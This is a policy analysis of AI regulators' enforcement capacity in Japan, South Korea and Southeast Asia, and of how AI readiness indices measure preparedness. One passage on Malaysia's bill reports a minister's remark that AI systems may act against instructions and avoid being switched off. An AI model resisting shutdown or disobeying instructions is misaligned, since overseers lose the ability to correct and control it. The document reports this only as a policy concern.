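| Order a fix | Advise only | Order the company to stop or correct a breach | No power over the company |
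| Punish | No penalty | Fine of up to 30 million won | No penalty |

South Korea looks much better prepared, and the deaths would let the ministry act despite the grace period. But it can only issue orders over breaches of the law, and it's not clear the company has committed a relevant one. The model is below the computing threshold, so the safety duties don't apply. A general chatbot probably isn't high-impact AI just because people ask it about medicine. The company should have appointed a representative because it has more than a million daily users, but appointing one wouldn't correct the doses.

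If the chatbot had instead given bad financial advice, and users had lost money but nobody had died, the ministry probably could not even investigate until the grace period ended.

Japan's safety institute and South Korea's, which has six evaluators, could confirm the fault by asking the public chatbot the same questions many times, but neither could easily find the cause without the company's records. Taiwan's agencies or universities could run the same kind of test. Officials in all three places could warn the public within hours, which might save more lives than a fine would. Laws on medicine or consumer protection might also give them stronger powers than the AI laws do.

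Japan's bill might not help either. The outline covers AI that criminals could use for cyberattacks or for terrorism with, for example, biological or nuclear weapons, and AI whose unexpected behaviour seriously disrupts society. A few deaths from bad medical advice may not count as serious disruption to society. If the chatbot instead helped criminals break into hospital networks, the case would fall well within the bill's scope, provided the model was powerful enough. South Korea's safety duties still wouldn't apply, because the amount of computing used in training would be the same.

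### Are the laws weak on purpose?

All three governments say they want light rules, and there is good evidence that they mean it. Japan's AI policy panels, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, met seven times from July 2024 and recommended combining existing laws with guidelines. They worried that Japan lagged other countries in developing and using AI, and they wanted the government to keep reviewing the rules as new risks appeared. The law firm Hogan Lovells says Japan chose to expand AI use before resorting to heavy regulation. The 2026 bill fits that plan, since its drafters still consider it inappropriate to regulate AI development as such.

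South Korea's ministry is just as open about its "minimum regulation" approach. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the aim of the grace period as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The association argues that the government neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. The documents are also evidence that the government did this deliberately. A shortage of staff doesn't explain the maximum fine of 30 million won either, because setting a higher maximum would not require more staff.

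The opposing view is that light rules hide how little these governments could enforce, and the best evidence for it comes from Japan. Japan chose not to fine companies, which can be a sensible policy, but it did investigate some and couldn't get answers. Even under a light approach, it needs those answers to tell when a new risk calls for a stricter rule, and its own working group called fast access to companies' information indispensable. The bill would partly fix this weakness.

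In South Korea the two explanations are harder to separate. A year without routine inspections gives companies time to prepare, and it also spares a very small team from doing many inspections. If the delay is mainly for the companies' benefit, the government should be using it to hire investigators and evaluators.

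## How prepared are Southeast Asia's regulators?

Most Southeast Asian regulators, unlike those in Tokyo and Seoul, have no AI law to enforce. Vietnam passed the region's first comprehensive binding AI law in December 2025, and Malaysia is drafting another. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks. At last count, the other eight countries had guidelines, drafts or neither.

### What the 2025 survey found

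The survey by Chua and colleagues is the broadest account of these regulators. Its roundtables had more than 1,000 participants and about 30 speakers, who included former ministers and agency directors, company staff, academics and campaigners. All eleven countries were represented, though there were fewer than three speakers per country on average. The country profiles cover what the speakers thought most important, so they can miss a problem that nobody raised. The listed contributors include a government IT security researcher from Brunei, but the one for Laos works for the United Nations Development Programme.

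The survey is also getting old. It describes the position in June 2025, and the Indonesian roundtable took place in September 2024.

The survey's division into six more mature countries and five less developed ones shows which governments had written policies, but not whether they could apply them.

The number of policy documents is also a poor measure of preparedness. AI Safety Asia's database listed 45 for Singapore since 2020, 23 for the Philippines, 18 for Indonesia, 17 for Thailand, 16 for Vietnam and 12 for Malaysia, including some that had nothing to do with safety. Vietnam and Malaysia had the fewest, yet Vietnam now has a binding AI law and Malaysia is preparing one.

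Besides tight budgets and low pay, Chua and colleagues name several problems that would get in a regulator's way:

- **Overlapping agencies.** In Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia it was unclear which agency did what. The Philippines had a patchwork of voluntary rules that covered some uses of AI better than others.
- **Weak follow-through.** Indonesia's 2019 programme to standardise government data ran out of steam, and a change of government in Thailand can end a policy.
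- **Poor data.** Without reliable statistics, officials can't easily tell whether a type of harm is growing.
- **Poor cybersecurity.** An attack in June 2024 hit 282 Indonesian government agencies, which had recovered only 2% of the affected data when the survey came out. Companies may hesitate to give confidential technical files to a government that can't protect them.

The table gives the latest position for the six more mature countries. The last three entries are from mid-2025 and may be out of date.

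| Country | Main AI rules | Binding? | Lead body | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks, including one for AI agents | Mostly not | Infocomm Media Development Authority | August 2026 |
| Vietnam | AI law, decree and list of high-risk systems | Yes, but the high-risk duties fall due in 2027 | Ministry of Science and Technology | August 2026 |
| Malaysia | Voluntary guidelines and a draft bill | Not yet | Ministry of Digital | November 2026 |
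| Thailand | Draft decree | No | Divided between agencies | June 2025 |
| Indonesia | Ethics circular and sector guidance | No | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | June 2025 |
| Philippines | Patchwork of voluntary rules and draft legislation | No | Divided between agencies | June 2025 |

### Singapore's voluntary system

Singapore published a general framework for AI governance in 2019 and revised it in 2020. It added one for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions and describes Singapore's governance tools as non-binding. Singapore does have narrow binding rules, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates.

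The government also gives companies tools to follow its advice. AI Verify, a free toolkit, lets a company check its system against principles such as fairness and transparency, and Project Moonshot offers similar tests for language models. Careful companies may learn a lot from these tests, but running them and publishing the results are voluntary.

Singapore has less of a skills shortage than elsewhere in the region. It has a safety institute with a modest budget and a team of testers inside government. Its national strategy sets a target of 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028, about one for every 400 residents. Few will become regulators, but an agency that wanted to hire would have people to choose from.

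Singapore lacks a general legal power over AI developers. If a foreign company refused to share its records, officials would have to find another law that applied, such as those on data protection or finance. Singapore could probably give its testers such powers fairly quickly, but a poorer neighbour would need much longer to train testers from scratch.

### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam took the opposite route and began with legal powers. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) replaced parts of another law on digital technology from the same year. It puts duties on providers, who place a system on the market under their own name, and on deployers, the businesses and agencies that use it. The duties depend on the level of risk:

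- A high-risk system could do significant damage to people's lives, health or rights, or to national security. Its provider must manage the risks, keep technical documents and logs, make sure a person can intervene, and assess the system before launch.
- A medium-risk system could mislead people who don't realise that they are dealing with AI. The provider and deployer must mainly be open about it.
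- Everything else is low-risk. Its provider has to explain the system to officials only if there are signs that it has broken the law or affected someone's rights.

Providers classify their own systems by risk. They must use an online portal to report medium-risk and high-risk systems to the Ministry of Science and Technology, the lead ministry for AI.

The law left most of the details to later rules, which arrived in stages:

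| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | The National Assembly passes the law |
| 1 March 2026 | The law takes effect |
| 30 April 2026 | The government issues the main decree, which takes effect the next day |
| 5 June 2026 | The portal is still not running |
| 30 June 2026 | The prime minister's office issues the list of high-risk systems |
| 15 August 2026 | The list takes effect |
| 1 March 2027 | Deadline for most existing systems, and for listed systems launched in the six months after 15 August |
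| 1 September 2027 | Deadline for existing systems in health care, education and finance |

For two months, companies in Vietnam had an AI law without its main decree. The missing online portal was a bigger problem, because companies launching medium-risk chatbots that spring had to report them through it. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) reports that the government had not announced a formal alternative.

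The strictest part of the law has not been enforced yet because, as of December 2026, no provider of a high-risk system has reached the compliance deadline.

### What Vietnam treats as high-risk

MLex's *Vietnam releases official list of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the list covers 46 types of system: 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in health care and banking, and one in the courts.

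In Vietnam, only AI systems on the government's high-risk list face the heavier duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The list leaves out AI used in hiring. Its health care entries cover surgical robots and similar systems, but not software that diagnoses patients. Unlike South Korea's law, it also has no category for powerful general-purpose models, so the ability to help someone hack a power station would not make a model high-risk.

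Many entries also apply only when no person reviews the AI's decision. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) classifies a lending system as high-risk if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves that decision, and the loan exceeds a threshold set by the central bank.

Suppose a bank's system handles 900 such loans a day. One officer spending 30 seconds on each could approve them all in seven and a half hours. By paying one more salary, the bank could argue that its system is no longer high-risk, although the officer would hardly have time to read the applications. Officials could reply that this isn't independent approval, but they would have to inspect the bank to find out how quickly the officer approves loans.

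At least six of the 46 types need certification by an outside body. Four make decisions about ethnic and religious policy, such as cutting off someone's benefits on suspicion of fraud. The other two are robots that treat patients without a health worker confirming each adjustment, and large-scale biometric identification for court cases. Providers can assess their own systems for at least 33 types, including driverless vehicles and software that gives aircraft permission to land. Aviation has its own safety certification, so self-assessment may not be the only check on that software, but the AI law still relies heavily on companies to judge themselves.

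### Who would enforce Vietnam's law?

The Ministry of Science and Technology shares the work with other ministries and with provincial governments. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning AI authority governance* also describes a decree that divides responsibility among several authorities. Dividing responsibility makes sense for transport or banking, where a specialist ministry knows the industry. It is riskier in the provinces, since each would need someone who understands AI or could ask the science ministry for help.

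Vietnam requires little paperwork. Providers declare the risk level of their own systems, and the portal is designed to issue an identification code automatically. Unlike in China, where officials test chatbots with questions before the public can use them, Vietnamese officials do not have to review most systems before launch. The ministry therefore needs far fewer people at that stage but depends more on later inspections.

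The inspection powers are fairly strong. Officials are to inspect high-risk systems periodically and can check medium-risk ones through reports or sample tests. During an inspection, companies must hand over technical files, logs and training data, but they don't have to reveal source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters when they explain a system. An inspector could read a company's records and query its model, but studying the model's inner workings takes rare skills and would probably require the company's cooperation.

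There is little evidence on who would carry out inspections. The law doesn't set a number of inspectors or reserve money for them. It does create a national AI development fund, but the fund's listed priorities are infrastructure, core technology, AI companies and training. The government's rollout plan, described in VietNamNet's *Risk-based, human-centred governance*, includes training on the law and its guiding documents, which should help officials apply the rules correctly but won't teach them to test a model.

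The AI law also left fines for later. The ministry has drafted penalties for the digital technology industry, with fines of up to 200 million dong (under $8,000) for organisations, according to index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND*. The draft may not cover the AI law, but it gives a sense of scale, and its maximum fine would be less than half of South Korea's. The draft's other penalties would hurt a company much more, since officials could revoke its licence or suspend its operations for up to 24 months.

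In May 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, proposed tougher penalties for fake news made with AI, according to Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). The ministry already enforces rules on cybersecurity and personal data, so it may well punish people who post deepfakes before the science ministry punishes a company for an unsafe system.

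The law's compensation rule does not depend on inspectors. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the victim even if everyone followed the rules. A hospital whose surgical robot injures a patient would have to pay, and could recover the money from the manufacturer only if their contract allowed it. This gives hospitals a reason to question manufacturers closely before they buy. But the patient still has to show that the robot caused the injury, and the rule covers only systems on the high-risk list.

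Vietnam passed its AI law before the procedures for enforcing it were ready. The portal was still missing three months after the law took effect, and guidance on how to assess a high-risk system was still pending in June. The government seems to have expected delays, because it gave existing systems 12 to 18 months to comply. Vietnam isn't unusual in needing more time. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the EU, which has much more experience of product regulation, has also revised its schedule for several high-risk duties.

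The claim that Vietnam's regulators are short of staff is plausible but unproven, because it rests mostly on the lack of any staffing figures. Better evidence will be available in March 2027. If by then the portal works, some bodies are ready to certify AI systems and the government has settled the fines, Vietnam will have taken only about 15 months to turn a new law into a working regulatory system.

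### Malaysia's unfinished bill

Malaysia is trying to build the regulator and write the law at the same time. It has had voluntary guidelines since September 2024 and a National AI Office since December 2024. In its *Regional Round-Up* (2026), Rajah & Tann Asia expected a bill to reach the cabinet in June 2026. In July the office was still consulting the public on the bill's main features, with three weeks for replies, and Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) expected parliament to receive the bill by the end of the year. By October the date had slipped to early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

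Malaysia's consultation paper proposes a Central AI Authority that would set the risk framework and support safety testing, investigate incidents and issue directions, and help companies and public bodies use AI well. The authority could also hand specific powers to existing regulators. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) explains that this would happen only where a regulator has enough legal authority and technical skill. For example, the central bank might supervise AI in lending, while the new authority covered industries with weaker regulators.

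That is a sensible answer to the problem of overlapping agencies, but if few existing regulators have the skills to supervise AI, the new authority will have to do it in many industries from its first day.

Malaysia's proposed definition of high risk could make this worse. A system is high-risk if it creates a risk of unintended harm, and the paper lists four basic kinds of harm: death, injury, unlawful loss of liberty and breaking any written law. Taken literally, that covers any chatbot that might defame someone, since defamation can break a written law. Vietnam's list leaves out systems that probably deserve attention, whereas Malaysia's definition could include so many that officials would have to ignore most of them. The authority could fix this by tailoring the duties to each class of system, as the paper allows.

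Under the paper's tiers, only systems that someone builds or uses with intent to cause harm would be banned. Gobind, Malaysia's digital minister, has told parliament that the government knows AI systems may act against instructions and avoid being switched off, as Anthropic had reported (Astro Awani, *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*). Few ministers in the region discuss loss of control so directly. But nobody intends such behaviour, so a system that acted this way would be classed as high-risk, and its developer could keep running it with safeguards.

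Incident reports could also take a lot of staff time. Vietnam requires reports only of serious incidents, within 72 hours if they are urgent. Malaysia's proposal covers all AI incidents, including near misses. Near misses are useful warnings, and the government wants to use the reports to find patterns and new weaknesses, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). But if 1,000 companies each sent in two reports a month, handling the 24,000 reports a year at one hour each would take 15 full-time officers, not counting time spent on investigations.

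Malaysia's government knows it needs more expertise. Gobind said new bodies such as AI Malaysia were very important for providing specialists who can measure AI's effectiveness and risks. The government is also developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute to research, test and assess risks. If the institute opens before the law takes effect, Malaysia will have avoided part of Vietnam's problem.

MyDIGITAL, a public corporation, has sought consultants for "comprehensive end-to-end" help with the bill, according to its notice *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*. This is weak evidence of a skills shortage, because governments often hire outside lawyers to draft complicated laws. Enforcement would be harder to outsource, since many of the experts for hire also advise the companies they would be inspecting.

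### Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines

By mid-2025 Thailand had a draft royal decree that borrowed the EU's system of risk levels. Thailand was also one of the few countries in the region to have considered generative AI in its policies. Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines had all taken first steps towards state-backed safety research.

Thailand also shows what a capable regulator can do without an AI law. In 2024 the Bank of Thailand set minimum security standards for mobile banking. Tilleke & Gibbins says the standards significantly reduced fraud by apps that drain people's accounts, but gives no figures. The fraudsters then moved to internet banking and to lenders that the rules didn't cover. In July 2026 the central bank proposed to extend the rules to both, phase out passwords sent by text message and require biometric checks for large payments.

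These measures should make AI-assisted fraud harder whichever model the criminals use. The central bank can enforce them by inspecting the banks it already supervises, without having to inspect a model. This approach would do little about a dangerous flaw in the model itself.

By June 2025, Indonesia had a national AI strategy from 2020, an ethics circular from 2023 and guidance from its financial regulator, but it had not adopted the comprehensive regulation the government had signalled for 2024–2025. It was the first country in Southeast Asia to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment, which found gaps in talent and research funding and recommended a national agency to coordinate AI policy. Speakers at the Indonesian roundtable worried about delivery companies and other gig-economy platforms using AI to set unrealistic targets for workers. An AI regulator would need help from labour inspectors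 to address this.

Money and geography make enforcement harder in Indonesia than in Singapore. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, who live in 38 provinces and speak hundreds of languages. In Highland Papua, only 14% of households had electricity in 2023, compared with 100% in Jakarta. An AI inspectorate in the capital could supervise national banks and platforms, but it would struggle to learn about harm in remote provinces or in languages its staff don't speak.

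In the Philippines, the outsourcing industry has made job losses a central concern. The government planned to base an ASEAN proposal in 2026 on its draft domestic legislation. Low pay would make it hard for any future Philippine regulator to hire testers. In July 2026, Safe AI Philippines called for a national institute to audit AI systems, which suggests that no existing body was doing so.

### The five less developed systems

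The other five countries are less prepared on paper, but they have different things to build on. This was their position in mid-2025:

| Country | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Brunei | A voluntary AI guide, a lead agency and a new personal data law | A national AI strategy and a cybersecurity law, which was in preparation |
| Cambodia | A draft strategy with 41 measures, a lead ministry and a committee that coordinates ministries | Any AI rules, and final laws on personal data and cybersecurity |
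| Laos | A digital economy plan and a nearly finished UNESCO assessment | Any AI rules, comprehensive data and cybersecurity laws, and specialists |
| Myanmar | Some official awareness of AI's importance | A consolidated data protection law, reliable infrastructure and peace |
| Timor-Leste | Plans for a UNESCO assessment | A consolidated data protection law and basic digital infrastructure |

Brunei is the easiest case, because it has money, a small population and an agency already in charge. It could probably copy a binding law almost as easily as it adapted ASEAN's guide, but would still need people to enforce it.

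Cambodia mostly uses AI from abroad, so its officials and experts want to regulate how it is used locally and avoid heavy duties on developers. A Cambodian regulator could require a bank to explain why its system refused a loan without knowing how an American company trained the underlying model. This takes fewer specialists than testing frontier models. Speakers at the Cambodian roundtable wanted less high-level strategy and more practical work, such as public education and retraining. The country's draft laws on cybersecurity and personal data, which date from 2022 and 2023, were still under review in 2025.

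In Laos, speakers recommended starting with basic digital skills and infrastructure, then developing data and local talent, and only later taking on large computing projects. An AI inspectorate would be premature under that plan, but Laos could still assign a few officials to handle complaints and pass on foreign warnings.

Advice about AI regulation is of little use to Myanmar while its civil war continues. A stronger surveillance or content law could also do harm, because the government enforcing it would be at war with part of its population.

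### The faulty chatbot in Southeast Asia

In the earlier example, an American chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. The company behind it has no office in Asia and ignores emails.

Vietnam's law fits this case better than South Korea's. A death counts as a serious incident whatever the system's risk level, so the provider must urgently fix, suspend or recall the chatbot and notify the authorities. Officials can also request a suspension or recall without first showing that the company broke another rule. However, only providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact in Vietnam, and general chatbots aren't on the high-risk list. If the company ignored officials as it ignores everyone else, they might have to ask internet providers to block the service.

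Singapore would confirm the fault fastest because it has testers and tools ready, but it could not order a fix under its AI frameworks. Malaysia could use only its older laws until the bill passes.

Laos would depend on someone else to notice the chatbot's mistake first. Its health ministry could repeat a warning from Singapore within hours, which may be the most useful thing any of these governments could do. But a test in English or Malay would not show whether the chatbot makes the same mistake in Lao, so Laos needs at least a few people who can run a simple test in Lao.

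### Could data protection authorities do the job?

Governments can avoid building a new regulator by making the authority that already protects personal data responsible for AI. Such authorities know how to investigate companies and demand records, and much AI uses personal data. Face recognition, credit scoring and leaks from chatbots are close to their existing work. Vietnam's decree reflects this overlap by letting companies use a data protection assessment in place of a separate AI risk file, or as part of one.

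The idea suits Singapore best, because its Personal Data Protection Commission helped write the country's first AI framework and can draw on the government's testers. It is also reasonable for the Philippines, which has had a National Privacy Commission since 2016, though the commission would need technical staff.

Thailand's data protection regulator presented draft guidance in July 2026 that would require organisations to keep detailed, up-to-date records of how they use personal data. These records would be very useful to an AI inspector. But seven years after the data protection law passed, the regulator was still consulting on basic matters, such as when an organisation must appoint a data protection officer. Making it responsible for AI as well might slow its work in both areas.

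Indonesia's 2022 data protection law took full effect in October 2024, before the government had set up the agency meant to enforce it. Vietnam's regulator is the Ministry of Public Security, which has staff and power, but people may be reluctant to complain to the police about an AI system that the police use.

The proposal saves nothing for Myanmar and Timor-Leste, which had no consolidated data protection law in 2025 and would have to create a data protection authority before they could expand it. Cambodia would first have to pass its draft law. Brunei is better placed because it has a new law, and such a small country has good reason to put both jobs in one agency.

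Even a strong data protection authority would often have no power over government use of AI, though a state agency that uses AI to cut off benefits can do as much damage as a bank that uses it to refuse loans. The data protection laws of Singapore and Malaysia don't apply to public agencies, and Thailand's exempts some government work, including national security and public safety. A Thai bill would extend the exemption to anti-corruption work.

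The other gap is harm that involves no personal data. The painkiller chatbot gives bad advice without leaking anything, and most of the transport systems on Vietnam's list control runways, traffic signals, refuelling and the like. For those systems, an aviation or transport regulator with two or three AI specialists would probably be more useful than a privacy commission.

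## What do the readiness rankings measure?

A readiness index scores or grades each country on how prepared it is for AI. Several of the best-known indices mainly measure readiness to use AI, which a country can have without being ready to control it. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 assessment is more relevant to AI safety because it is about controlling frontier AI.

### Where 24 countries fall short

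The assessment covers 24 countries, seven of them from this region: China, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a grade of S (the best), A, B, C or D on each of 22 indicators. An S or an A means a country has "relatively stable arrangements" in that area.

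| Indicator | Countries graded S or A | Approximate number out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating AI standards | About two-thirds | 16 |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds | 16 |
| Safety research | Nearly half | 11 |
| Responding to incidents | Around 40% | 10 |
| Red teaming and safety audits | Fewer than 40% | At most 9 |
| Sharing risk information across borders | Fewer than 30% | At most 7 |
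| Reporting incidents | About a quarter | 6 |
| Controls on deployment | About a fifth | 5 |

Governments in Asia and well beyond it have made more progress on writing standards than on testing models or stopping unsafe ones. At most nine of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for red teaming, so at least 15 don't. Even if those 15 include all seven of the region's countries, they also include at least eight of the 17 elsewhere. By the same calculation, a minimum of about 11 of the 17 lack stable arrangements for incident reporting. Indonesia may well have no proper system for reporting AI incidents, and most of the countries outside the region don't have one either.

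High-income countries do better overall, especially in safety research, evaluation and specialised bodies. But at least four of the 13 high-income countries in the sample lack stable arrangements for red teaming.

On average, the eight upper-middle-income countries are well behind the rich ones and about level with the three poorer countries in the sample (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). Four of the eight are in the region (China, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam), so this is weak evidence that the region's middle-income countries lag behind. The other four (Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye) may account for more of the gap, and an average that includes both China and Indonesia describes neither very well.

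The sample leaves out Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan and all five of the least developed ASEAN systems. The researchers chose countries partly for the availability of public information, which tends to exclude the governments that publish least. They warn against applying the results to other countries, so we can't use the assessment to judge how far behind Laos is.

### How Japan would earn its grade for safety research

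The rules for each indicator are public, so it is possible to work out roughly what grade a country should get. The indicator for safety research capacity rests on six facts. Here they are with the answers for Japan:

1. **Does the country have a national institution, laboratory or programme for AI safety research?** Yes, it has its AI safety institute.
2. **Does the government have dedicated funding for such research?** Yes. The December 2025 package included money for research on the transparency of generative models.
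3. **Has the government or a national institution published a method for assessing AI risks, or a scheme for sorting them?** Probably. The institute has written guides for companies, though a strict grader might not accept them.
4. **Has the government or a national institution published a report on AI safety or risk since 2024?** Yes, the institute published a paper on known attacks in June 2025.
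5. **Have the country's institutions published safety research since 2024?** Yes, Japanese universities publish it regularly.
6. **Do they take part in international safety research or joint testing?** Yes. For example, the institute joined Singapore's red-teaming round in January 2026.

A country gets an S if it has the institution, the report, the funding and the method. An A requires the institution, the report, and either the funding or the method. Any one of the institution, the method or the report is enough for a B. The other two facts matter only for a C, and a country with none of the six gets a D.

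Japan should therefore get an S if the guides count as a method and an A if they don't. Either grade would put it among the countries with stable arrangements, even though the Japanese government says its institute lacks the people and computing power to build testing tools.

The grade is so generous because none of the six facts requires a minimum budget or number of staff. The 23-fold increase in the Japanese institute's budget wouldn't have changed any of the answers, and an institute of 30 people counts the same as one of 200.

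The lower grades require even less. If the risk levels in Vietnam's AI law count as a scheme for sorting risks, Vietnam gets at least a B for safety research capacity, even if it employs no safety researchers. One paper from one university is enough for a C. The indicator is useful for finding countries that have done nothing, but it can't show whether the others are doing enough.

### What the grading favours

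Some of the scoring rules favor particular styles of government. On the indicator for tracking AI systems, a country without a registration or filing scheme can't get more than a C, however skilled its testers are. China's public filing registry and its inspections should earn it at least an A, but the tests behind that registry mostly concern what a chatbot says and leave out dangerous capabilities.

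Rules must also mention AI to count toward a country's grade. The Bank of Thailand's security standards for mobile banking help against AI-assisted fraud, but they would not raise Thailand's grade because they are general banking rules. A country that mentions AI in its laws will therefore look better prepared than one whose regulators already deal with the problem under general rules.

A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, and they say that an arrangement may still exist. This matters most for secretive governments. For example, one of the facts the researchers check is whether a dedicated budget for AI governance is public, so a government that spends heavily but publishes nothing would get a "no".

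The 11 members of the writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was one of the three co-leads, and the contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax as well as European safety researchers. The writers were partly grading their own work, because China gets credit for having a national safety institute or an equivalent and for any safety benchmark released by a Chinese organisation, including the Beijing institute's.

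The published rules leave less room for favouritism, since anyone can check a grade against the documents. The researchers also refuse to combine the grades into a score for each country, and say that nobody should read the results as a ranking. That makes the assessment less quotable than its rivals, but it is the right decision, because nobody knows how many points to deduct from a country that has excellent red teams but no incident-reporting system.

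### What the other indices count

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks countries by how well placed their governments are to adopt and govern AI, with an emphasis on public services, according to CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has an AI Preparedness Index that covers whole economies. A separate report by the World Internet Conference lists the IMF index's four dimensions as digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics.

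The Global Index on Responsible AI starts from human rights. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes its 38 indicators, which range from children's rights to the price of devices. Only one specifically covers safety and security, meaning the prevention of technical failures and vulnerabilities. Three other policy indicators in the same group cover redress, impact assessments, and misinformation and violence that AI makes easier.

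| Index | What a high score means | Countries | Place of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference, 2026 | The country has documented arrangements for controlling frontier AI | 24 | 4 of 22 indicators on technical safety, and others on incidents |
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | The government is ready to use and govern AI | 195 | A "resilience" category that includes social risk |
| IMF | The economy is ready to adopt AI | 142 | No separate dimension; regulation and ethics comes closest |
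| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 | The government protects people's rights where AI is concerned | 135 | 1 of 38 indicators |

If all 38 indicators in the responsible AI index counted equally, moving from the worst possible safety record to the best would raise a country's score by less than three points out of 100. The actual weights are not equal, but a country could clearly score well on that index, or on the IMF's, with hardly anyone testing models.

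A government can score high on readiness to use AI and still face more risk. One that quickly puts AI into welfare offices and police stations looks ready by that standard, but it also has more systems that could fail. Its safety depends on whether its inspectors have kept up with those systems.

### The region's results

East Asia does very well in the Oxford Insights ranking. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reports that China ranks sixth in the world, Singapore seventh, South Korea eighth, Japan 14th and Taiwan 26th. Thailand is 32nd, Malaysia 37th, Indonesia 42nd and the Philippines 49th. The Philippines scores 57.76 out of 100, above the regional average of 49.11. Much of the region is ahead of most of the world in readiness to use AI, but that is not the same as readiness to control it.

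Comparing these results with the previous year's is risky because Oxford Insights seems to have reorganised the index between the two editions. That probably explains more of the changes in score and rank than anything the governments did. In 2024 China scored 72.01 and came fifth in the region, behind Singapore, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, according to Databoks' *Singapore the most AI ready East Asian nation*. In 2025 it scored 75.55 and came first. The Philippines rose seven places in the world even though its score fell slightly, from 58.51. South Korea dropped five places while its government was preparing to apply a new AI law.

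The scores for individual categories are also hard to take at face value, because a policy score could be accurate and still be a poor guide to enforcement. The Asia Business Daily reports that South Korea got 96 points for policy capacity, more than the United States. That score came out in December 2025, a month before the country's AI law took effect. Since then, the science ministry has delayed most fines, and the agency responsible for high-impact AI has been short of staff.

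At the bottom of the table, countries in very different situations had similar scores in 2024. Cambodia had 36.63 points, Laos 36.08, Myanmar 34.26 and Timor-Leste 33.68. Cambodia was drafting a national AI strategy while Myanmar was in a civil war, but their scores differed by only 2.4 points, which doesn't help anyone decide where advice on AI regulation would be useful.

China's rank depends a good deal on who compiles the index and what it measures. An index that a Fudan University research centre released in Shanghai in July 2026 ranks China second in the world for AI governance, behind the United States, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The report praises China for balanced growth and for sharing AI's benefits. An index that gives points for sharing technology with poorer countries would favour China whoever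 compiled it, so the difference between second and sixth isn't necessarily due to national loyalty.

The responsible AI index is better at separating promises from practice. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) finds that 126 of 135 governments have made some commitment to responsible AI, yet the average score is only about 35 out of 100. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a government had an active policy framework, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South, the index's term for the poorer part of the world.

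They also found that binding rules covered 22% of the cases with an active framework in the Global South and 58% in the North. Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, argues in a foreword that poorer countries keep their rules voluntary because they depend on foreign technology and have little bargaining power, not because they lack legal skill. Vietnam complicates this argument because it also relies on foreign models but has passed a binding law. However, the law's heaviest duties aren't due until 2027, and Dhar may still be right that a country in Vietnam's position can demand little of an American developer.

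The 2026 edition of the index uses data up to 30 September 2025, so it does not cover Vietnam's law at all and stops before South Korea's took effect. It therefore describes both countries as they were before their most important change.

Adams and colleagues conclude that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect harm to people, but the World Internet Conference found technical safety to be one of the weakest areas. Both can be right, because Adams and colleagues mostly examined which subjects governments' policies cover. A country's policy can cover technical safety at length even if nobody there tests AI systems.

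### How far the indices agree

*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven leading AI-readiness indices that found an average correlation of only 33% to 47%, where zero means no linear relationship and 100% means a perfect one. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, countries' scores on one index account for about 11% to 22% of the variation in their scores on another.

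Indices that measure different things can be expected to disagree somewhat. This becomes a problem when people quote them all as measures of "AI readiness". An official in Manila could cite the Philippines' rank of 49th as evidence of progress, while a campaigner could cite the country's fragmented, voluntary rules to argue the opposite, and both would have their facts right.

According to the comparison, national averages also hide large differences within countries. This is a serious flaw in a score for Indonesia, where conditions in Jakarta and Highland Papua are very different.

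### Do the scores reward paper institutions?

Albayaydh and Flechais raise a more basic objection, that most of these indices assess the state and treat the result as a sign of how well its people are protected. Their main example is a cybersecurity assessment that has been run more than 120 times in over 85 countries, and they see the same design in newer AI indices such as the AGILE Index, which grades national AI governance. A country can score well for having a data protection law that most households have never heard of, or for running an awareness campaign that reached few people.

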